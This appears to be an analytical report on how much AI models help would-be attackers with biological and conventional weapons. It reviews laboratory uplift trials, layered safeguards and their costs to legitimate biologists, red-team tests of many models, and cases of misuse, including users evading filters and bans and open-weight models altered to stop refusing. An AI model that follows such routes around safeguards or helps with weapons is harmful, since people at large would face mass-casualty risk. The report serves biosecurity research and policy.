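| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected models to make the smallest relative difference. The ratio of their two medians was 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. The survey included so few virologists that the match may be luck.

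The result made forecasters slightly less worried. Before it, their median estimate was a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Afterward, the median fell to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that, in a repeat of the trial, 25 percent of beginners succeeded with models and only 5 percent without them. The median forecaster would then put the risk of such an outbreak at 0.7 percent, roughly double the estimate before the trial. Forecasters evidently thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would raise the risk by much less than five times, which is consistent with the argument that an attacker faces several other difficulties.

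### A pilot at Los Alamos and unpublished British studies

An earlier trial was too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The recruits attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, five with access to the internet and ChatGPT o1 and five with access to only the internet.

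On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in the model's favor would occur by chance about one time in four.

After a second attempt, four of five had succeeded in the group with the model and three of five in the internet group. The internet group's figure is uncertain, because the paper describes only one additional success there, which would bring its total to two. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the final numbers do not measure what people could do without that help.

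The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the trial did better, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies will rarely have enough participants for a firm statistical result, so they should focus on how AI helps or misleads people.

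Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in internal studies that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute has published few details of these results.

That describes ability, but doesn't show uplift without a comparison group. In the Active Site trial, some beginners succeeded at every task without a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, does give a comparison for written protocols, in which non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. The institute also confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols were feasible, and it hopes to publish more of its research on how models affect people's success in the laboratory.

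### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the Active Site result as evidence that practical skill is the main obstacle. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compared that result with the large gains novices made in a computer-based trial published the same month. It concluded that AI was lowering the mental barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also noted that neither trial covered beginners who use AI for the design and leave the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory.

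The results for single tasks do not fully fit that explanation. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 42 of the 76 people who had only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right materials and method, which a person can do on a computer, but more than 80 percent of both groups failed.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for the reason in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original data suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 succeeded, so poor laboratory skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

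Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so some of the people who seemed to lack practical skill were following a plan that could not work.

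If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. The 41 percent may be too high for those who chose badly, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

If the number finishing all three core tasks had doubled along with it, eight people with models would have finished, compared with five without. That is still fewer than the 13 needed for a significant result. Correcting the models' mistakes on this task could therefore have helped a good deal without changing the trial's main finding.

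### Old models and inexperienced users

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in its last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Beginners write many such questions, so this improvement could matter more to them than to experts.

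Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, though. No controlled laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, covers newer models, but it tests how AI agents interpret laboratory data, not what people achieve.

After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of beginners with models to finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Forecasters had overestimated how well people using AI would do in this trial, but Parry and colleagues note that most forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests.

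The speed of AI development makes such trials hard to keep current. Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, writes in an essay that companies launched four frontier models during the trial. Developers often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. In the essay, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months, testing several models together, and using quicker written tests in between.

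This would work only where a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models. Righetti also argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take time to develop.

The trial was harder to staff than to fund, because it took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two leading written biology tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million).

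Another criticism is that participants used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for the model to comment on. Everyone had only four hours of general training in using AI. Righetti accepts that the trial may have underestimated what the models can do, because the results also depended on how well people used them.

However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is some evidence that heavier use would not have solved the problem. It isn't conclusive, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to better training could distinguish between these explanations.

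### Would a real attacker do better?

The participants worked for an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the work, and a committed attacker might work harder. Participants also could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The time limit alone could matter a great deal, since experts in the survey described earlier gave a science graduate a much better chance after a year than after three months.

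But the recruits attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They had advantages an attacker would lack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, nobody had to work in secret, and the virus was simpler to produce than some that cause disease. The recruits practiced the stages separately and never had to combine them into one project. The 6 percent success rate under these conditions is therefore not an estimate of how often a beginner could make a dangerous virus at home.

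A determined person would probably do better with or without a model, so the laboratory trial underestimates uplift only if extra time and effort help people with a model more than people without one. That happened in the computer-based trial of novices, where only the scores of people with models kept improving. In the laboratory, the model group's lead in the early steps is weak evidence of the same effect, but nobody has run a longer trial to check.

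### Beginners or trained biologists?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. Trained biologists may benefit from each new model before beginners do, so governments that wait for a trial in which beginners succeed could notice the danger late. Some past attackers had scientific training, including recruits to Aum and, if the FBI was right, the sender of the anthrax letters.

A modest benefit from a model could add more successes among experts than among novices. Righetti's earlier estimates put the chance of success without AI at 20 percent for trained biologists and 1 percent for novices. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely for both groups, it would add eight successes per 100 attempts by biologists and fewer than one per 100 by novices. The real ratios could be quite different, because experts already know much of what a model would tell them.

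The case for studying beginners is that there are many of them and that specialists disagreed widely about what they could do. The trial reduced that disagreement by measuring a baseline. If a future trial finds that 20 percent of beginners succeed with models, researchers can compare that with this trial's figure of about 7 percent.

The Active Site data cannot settle whether novices or experts gain more from models. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of models on participants' ability to grow cells depended on how much biology they already knew. But everyone in the trial knew little biology, so the result provides very little evidence about someone with a doctorate.

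No controlled trial seems to have tested whether a model helps trained biologists in the laboratory, partly because they are harder to recruit than beginners and their skills vary so much that two small groups may differ from the start. A trial could address this by comparing each biologist's performance on two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half of the biologists using the model first.

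Trials with teams of experts working on something new are harder to design, because nobody can say in advance exactly what would count as success. The research itself could also be dangerous and would need closer oversight. Righetti still wants researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now, because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

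## How much of this help can people actually get?

Many of the trials described so far used models without their normal safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help than the participants did. How much less depends mainly on who runs the model. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can block answers, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do almost none of this once it publishes the model's files.

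### How safeguards reduce help

Developers have four main ways to limit dangerous help. They can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can add filters, which are separate programs that block questions and answers that look dangerous. They can monitor use by keeping records of conversations, so that staff can notice a pattern that no single message shows and close the account. They can also use vetted access, giving a less restricted version only to people whose identity and workplace they have checked.

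Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program.

A user who triggers a filter may still get an answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer the questions that its safeguards flagged. On those questions, a user with access to Fable 5 gets little more help than an older model would have given.

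Several imperfect safeguards together can stop many more dangerous requests than any one of them alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that refusals stop 80 percent of dangerous requests, filters stop 80 percent of the rest, and monitoring catches half of what remains. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, 20 would succeed. The real number would probably be higher, because a request that seems harmless enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

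A user's motive is the hardest thing to judge from a conversation. Vaccine researchers and attackers may want the same information, and a capable attacker can hide the reason for asking. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, after finding suspicious accounts, concluded that it would need "account and institutional signals" to tell legitimate users from others. But Chan and colleagues point out that checking someone's employer does not stop an insider. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded sent the anthrax letters, would probably have passed such a check.

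### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model can come with refusals, but most other safeguards depend on the developer's computers.

| Safeguard | Public model run by its developer | Vetted-access model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, but fewer | Yes, but users control their own copies |
| Filters | Yes | Yes, but looser | Only if the person running it adds them |
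| Monitoring by the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks on who is using it | Limited | Identity and workplace | None |
| Withdrawal after release | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, argues that publishing a model could be an irreversible and catastrophic mistake. It says people can probably remove the refusals from any open-weight model, but notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether this is true of the newest and largest ones. Some models are also too big to run on a home computer, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). The article treats that size as a practical obstacle rather than a safeguard, because a company with enough computers can run the model for other people.

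Open-weight models already contain a great deal of biological knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including its own Beam. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, they scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. Beam refused about 65 percent of a separate set of high-risk biology requests. Only one other model refused more, and ten of the 13 refused 36 percent or fewer.

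Safeguards on a company's own model can therefore block only the help that open-weight models don't already give. In the earlier invented example, 4 in 100 people succeeded with an open-weight model and 5 in 100 with a newer one, so perfect safeguards on the newer model would prevent only one success per 100 attempts. However, the laboratory trial raised doubts about uplift from frontier models, and those doubts apply to open-weight models too.

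Specialized biological tools are even harder to control through user accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. These tools usually require expertise, so free access helps trained biologists more than novices.

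### How do developers judge their current models?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with making weapons that already exist. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use a novel weapon.

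The lower threshold matters more for most of the attackers discussed so far, because a novice or a small cell doesn't need to invent a weapon. A lone attacker with a known contagious pathogen could in principle cause an epidemic without any help that falls under CB-2. The higher threshold mainly concerns experts and governments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published on September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological and chemical tests. It still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, and these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

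In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours with the model to work on a scenario about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

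These large savings are estimates based on graders' and participants' opinions about what would have happened without the model. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing papers and analyzing data, but it exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing it. He expects someone to find a way around the models' current weaknesses eventually, and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal such a jump in capability beforehand.

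A jump could happen even if the model itself improved gradually. Suppose a plan has ten parts that must all be right. If a model gets each part right 70 percent of the time, independently, the whole plan works about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per part, it works 11 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 35 percent. Graders who looked at each part would see steady progress while the share of workable plans rose more than tenfold. Anthropic's feasibility scores offer some protection against missing this rise because they cover the whole plan, but a few plans per model are not enough to detect its start.

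Testing at this level also relies heavily on people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the last new automated test for CB-2 came with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Human exercises are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and small, and Anthropic released new models on September 1, September 22 and November 9. Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself in a voluntary policy, and it put three new versions of that policy into effect between late April and early July 2026.

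The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction. Its "High" level covers meaningful help for people with basic technical training in creating a known biological threat, and its "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would help attackers with low or medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale. The companies' thresholds differ, so a model that crosses one may not cross another.

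### The Beam trial

Reflection AI published Beam as an open-weight model, so it had to decide before release whether the risk was acceptable. It compared Beam with models that people could already download and rated its effect "Limited" for biological weapons. Under Reflection AI's policy, this rating means that a model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond that of comparable open-weight models.

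In one small trial, 20 people with no scientific background and no more than an undergraduate education had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task related to biological weapons, with only an AI model to help them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. An expert judged the plans on 14 indicators, which made up 80 percent of the score. The other 20 percent reflected how far each plan got through the necessary stages without failing.

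| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Almost all of the difference came from one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. The other nine Kimi users averaged about 1.1. Reflection AI calls the result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but says it was not statistically significant. It concludes only that neither model gave novices material help.

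That conclusion fits the 17 people who scored zero, since a person who scores zero with a model cannot have gained anything from it on this scale. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss. It was the only high score among the ten people who used Kimi K3, so the share of similar novices who would do as well with that model could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a few percent could matter if many people tried, although a score of 56 on paper does not mean the plan would have worked.

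The zeros are also hard to explain. Beam and Kimi K3 may have refused to help or given bad advice, or the participants may have asked poor questions. The cause matters for an open-weight model because a refusal protects only while it stays in place, whereas a lack of knowledge limits everyone who downloads the model. Both models beat the experts' reference scores on the biology tests, which suggests that a lack of factual knowledge was not the main reason for the zeros.

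### What changes when the baseline is another model?

The Beam trial had no group that used only the internet, so it did not measure how much either model helps beyond internet search. If people with only the internet had averaged zero, Kimi K3 would have added 6.6 points and Beam 0.4. If they had averaged 3, people using Beam would have scored lower than people with only the internet. The difference between the Beam and Kimi K3 scores would be the same in both cases.

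It makes some sense for a company deciding whether to publish a model to compare it with existing ones, because a model that gives attackers the same help as one already available adds little danger. Anyone who wanted Kimi K3 could already download it, and keeping Beam private would not have changed that.

But a low marginal risk does not mean a model is safe. If half the participants had written workable plans with Kimi K3, and half had done so with Beam, Beam could still have received a "Limited" rating. This approach attributes all of the added risk to the first company to publish a dangerous model, and almost none to companies that later match it. The baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can recall the models that set it.

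Two models with the same score may also add different amounts of risk if more people are able to use one of them. Reflection AI reports that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power that many similar models need to produce answers, so more people can afford to run it privately.

Reflection AI also considered other evidence, including tests by outside organizations and the practical difficulties of making a weapon. It is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. An internet-only group in those trials would make it possible to measure both the total help people get from AI and how much the newest model adds.

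### Tests of many public models

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, has tested whether AI models will help someone who asks about an attack. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the pilot, which graded nearly 2,500 written answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers offered substantial help with a weapon or an attack meant to kill many people, more than a normal web search would provide. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, they warned about the danger but gave the information anyway.

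Those averages include two models that had been altered to stop refusing, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving them out would raise the refusal rate from 57 to about 61 percent if each model was asked the same number of questions, so the other models still gave a great deal of help.

Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest along with Anthropic's Claude, so open-weight models were not always more willing to help. The more important difference is that Anthropic can change Claude for all its users after someone finds a problem, while Falcon3's developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

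The pilot provides more evidence about conventional attacks than about biological ones. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave technically accurate practical instructions, and the example in the article concerns explosives. Yet the models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives, a higher rate than in the test as a whole. The published totals do not show how many of the useful answers concerned biology.

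In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on a larger test by the same group. The test covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, which meant giving at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scoring below 90 out of 100 overall.

This is a strict standard, so the result does not mean that three in five answers were dangerous. For example, a model that fully answered only one in 200 such questions would have a 63 percent chance of failing a test with 200 of them. A strict standard makes sense for information that could kill many people, because one answer may be enough, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of how often an attacker would get help.

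The pilot compared the answers with what an automated web search could find, but it didn't test whether a would-be attacker could understand the answers, notice mistakes or act on them. *Guardrails Under Test* calls its figures a lower bound because each question was a single message, whereas people in real conversations can ask again. Asking again can also attract attention, at least where a company monitors its users.

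In reply to those who expect terrorists to prefer simple, reliable tools, the article also argues that a downloaded model without refusals is such a tool, because it is cheap, easy to use and private. This is a good reason to expect extremists to use such models, but it doesn't show that they will choose biology. A chatbot can be simple and reliable without making a biological weapon so, and the same chatbot could help with a bomb.

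Tech Against Terrorism (2026) proposes controls on how companies test and distribute open-weight models, rather than a ban. It also lists the benefits of open models, including privacy, lower costs and independence from a few large companies.

### What safeguards cost biologists

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless people. Suppose ten out of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous one it caught.

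Anthropic changed its safeguards because of this problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent in August 2026. In the invented example, an 85 percent cut in false alarms would leave about 1,500 interruptions. The reduction shows how much less often the safeguards now interrupt biologists, but not whether dangerous requests also get through more often.

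Fable 5 continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The blocks therefore mainly affect a small group of scientists, some of whom study the diseases that biosecurity is supposed to prevent. Anthropic said in June that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about biology, so the rate for a virologist was probably much higher. Stephen Turner, who writes the newsletter *Paired Ends*, tried Fable 5.2 in November and was impressed, but warned in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real biology work would probably run into a safeguard.

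Vetted access can give many of these scientists the full model. It is likely to work best for people at established institutions and worst for independent researchers or small laboratories that have trouble proving who they are. Sending flagged questions to a weaker model also helps scientists, who still get an answer, though it may not be good enough for difficult work.

Better models may also make fewer mistakes about which requests to refuse. Reflection AI used one model to teach Beam about safety. When it trained a larger version of that model with the same data and methods, unnecessary refusals fell by nearly half, while success at refusing harmful requests fell by only about 3 percent. In a separate test, Beam answered 97 percent of harmless biology questions. But these were single questions written for a test, and a long research project gives a model many more chances to refuse.

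The balance between the benefits and burdens of safeguards will also change as open-weight models improve. A biologist whom Fable blocks can use one of these models instead, which makes the safeguards less of a burden, but an attacker can do the same. Strict safeguards on a frontier model are easiest to justify where the model can give dangerous help that no open-weight model can match.

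## What have extremists and suspicious users sought from AI so far?

Police investigations, interviews with former fighters, and company reports on blocked requests and closed accounts give a partial picture of how people have tried to misuse AI. Most of the extremists in these records wanted help with bombs and attack plans. The most worrying biological requests came from working scientists, but nobody has shown that any of them was planning an attack.

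### Five biological cases at Anthropic

Most public information about suspicious biology requests comes from one company, Anthropic. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic chose five cases to illustrate the difficult judgments it has to make, so they don't show how common such use is.

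| Case | General subject | Claude's part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a virus spreads and evades immunity | Filters blocked the first requests, but Claude later edited research documents |
| 2 | How a virus adapts to new hosts | Data analysis and study design, using older models |
| 3 | How viruses disable immune defenses | A complete grant application |
| 4 | Venom toxins as possible medicines | A catalog of toxins and software for designing new ones |
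| 5 | Redesigned toxins, mostly for medical aims | Research help and progress reports |

All the people involved were working scientists, and several had links to a state. The first project was planned for a military research institute, and the two toxin projects were part of government-supported programs. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

All five projects could have had a peaceful purpose. Knowing how a virus becomes more dangerous can help health authorities recognize a natural threat early, but it can also help someone create a dangerous virus. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields like these. The scientist in the fifth case told Claude to describe some of the materials vaguely in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but researchers also have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

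Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had used a chatbot, their conversations would have looked innocent because the researchers were sincere.

The amount of help varied widely. The scientist in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models. Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus. They also allowed most of the toxin work,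 since Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The estimates of how much Claude helped are Anthropic's own judgments, made without a comparison group.

These users are more like Bruce Ivins, who had training and a laboratory, than like a novice or a terrorist cell. The cases therefore support the experts who worry most about sophisticated users, but they are very weak evidence about what terrorists want from AI.

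Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It interprets its findings as evidence that researchers linked to these states routinely evade its controls, not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

Outsiders can't check this account. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because identifying people who may be innocent could endanger them. An independent virologist therefore can't read the conversations and judge whether the help really was clerical or whether the projects were as worrying as they sound. Anthropic also uses the cases to argue for limiting advanced biology to verified users, a policy it has already adopted, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the report also includes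 details that embarrass Anthropic, such as the fact that the operator of the platform in the first case was using Claude again within days of being banned.

### Rockets, drones and torpedoes

Anthropic's report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. The four projects were for guided rockets and missiles, a defense against torpedoes, a swarm of attack drones, and a system for choosing which air defenses to jam or attack. In the other two, a Russian buyer sought goods with both civilian and military uses, and a Chinese user collected information about foreign microwave weapons.

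The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon.

That exchange shows one way AI could help more with a rocket than with a pathogen. A failed launch is obvious at once and produces data that a model can analyze. Someone working secretly on a biological weapon would have fewer chances to learn this way.

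These cases are also poor evidence about terrorism. None involved plans to commit a mass shooting or drive a truck into a crowd. The people in the four development cases already had expertise and equipment, and at least one of the Chinese users was probably a defense researcher. Anthropic thinks the drone developers were a small freelance team rather than a Russian state body, although they claimed to have government funding.

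Anthropic selected the five biological cases and six conventional ones because they were notable, so the similar counts are not evidence that the two kinds of misuse are about equally common. A request about an ordinary gun might not have seemed notable enough to include.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The best evidence about an organized terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls her work one of the first in-depth field studies of how an active terrorist organization has adopted frontier AI.

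*Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026) reports that Juelich's study relies mainly on 57 interviews with 27 people. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. Some of the 27 had belonged to the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which split from Boko Haram. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, a publication on African security.

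Boko Haram members described AI as a "go-to problem-solver" that helped them plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that foreign operatives had trained them to use both American and Chinese chatbots. When trenches around military bases stopped ISWAP's attacks, its commanders asked AI how to get motorcycles across, a question that a researcher designing a test of AI models would probably never have thought of. Eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

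Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Juelich regards this as a warning that terrorists might seek AI help with chemical or biological weapons. The same facts also fit the argument that terrorists prefer simple weapons, since the group was enthusiastic about AI and had some interest in mass killing, yet used chatbots to improve its bombs.

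The interviews can't rule out a secret biological project. If one member in 20 knew about such a project and the 27 interviewees were a random sample of the group, there would still be a 25 percent chance that none of them knew. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and far fewer than one member in 20 might know about a well-hidden project.

It is also unclear how much AI helped. Boko Haram was making bombs long before ChatGPT, and its members might have solved the same problems with manuals or advice from experienced fighters. People recalling events from a year or more earlier may give a new technology too much credit. The interviewees had left the group by the end of 2024, so they had used models much weaker than today's.

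Still, several people who had been inside the group described using AI for real operations, which no controlled trial can show. Juelich told HSToday that researchers had significantly underestimated how far terrorist groups had adopted AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the expected threats from AI remain hypothetical. The Boko Haram study makes that argument harder to maintain for bombs and attack planning, but the argument still holds for biological weapons.

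### Chatbots in attacks and plots in the West

Police have also found AI use by people acting alone. On January 1, 2025, a serving American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said the soldier had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack. The soldier died of a self-inflicted gunshot, and seven other people had minor injuries.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors described him as an anti-natalist. Anti-natalism is one of the beliefs that Righetti thought could motivate someone to cause an epidemic, but prosecutors said this man had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

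*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and late October 2026. The analysis focused on help with preparing attacks rather than propaganda. In one recent case, Montreal police arrested a teenager in August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect might have used AI to plan it.

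A chatbot can take over part of the role that "virtual planners" used to play for lone attackers. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass describes how these planners contacted people on social media from conflict zones and encouraged them to carry out attacks. Dass doesn't think AI has replaced them, but says that some lone actors now go to ChatGPT for support. A chatbot is available at any hour, and using one doesn't require contact with a terrorist who may be under surveillance.

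The rise in recorded cases doesn't prove that AI is causing more attacks. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used them too. To take an invented example, if half of all young men regularly used a chatbot, we'd expect about half of young male attackers to use one, even if AI had made no attack easier. Police can recover an attacker's questions but can't observe what that person would have done without the answers. The Las Vegas bomber had years of military training and may have needed very little help.

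There is better evidence that chatbots will sometimes answer such questions. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable attack plans, as Juelich notes.

### AI may also make conventional attacks deadlier

| Record | Who used AI | What they wanted | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
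| Anthropic's biological cases | Working scientists, several linked to a state | Help with research on viruses and toxins | No known weapon or attack |
| Anthropic's conventional cases | Engineers, researchers and buyers in three countries | Weapons software, parts and intelligence | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Boko Haram study | Members of an active terrorist group | Attack plans, weapons repair and explosives | Members said it helped |
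| Las Vegas and Palm Springs, 2025 | Two men acting alone | Help preparing explosions | Two explosions, in which only the attackers died |

So far, AI has a clearer connection with conventional violence than with biological attacks, so the danger from guns and bombs may also be changing. If we measured only how much AI helps with biology and assumed that everything else stayed the same, we would overstate the difference AI makes to biological weapons compared with conventional ones.

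Conventional attacks already succeed often, so AI can't raise their success rate much, but it could make each successful attack deadlier. In the invented figures used earlier, a model raised conventional successes from 600 to 610 in 1,000 attempts, at 10 deaths per success, which added 0.1 deaths per attempt. If the model's advice also raised deaths per success from 10 to 11, the total increase would be 0.71 deaths per attempt, about seven times as large. Some former Boko Haram members described this kind of help when they talked about improving explosives.

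Better conventional weapons could also make terrorists less interested in biological weapons, since they would have less reason to begin a long project that will probably fail. But a group used to asking AI for technical help may become more willing to attempt something unfamiliar. The Boko Haram interviews are compatible with both possibilities.

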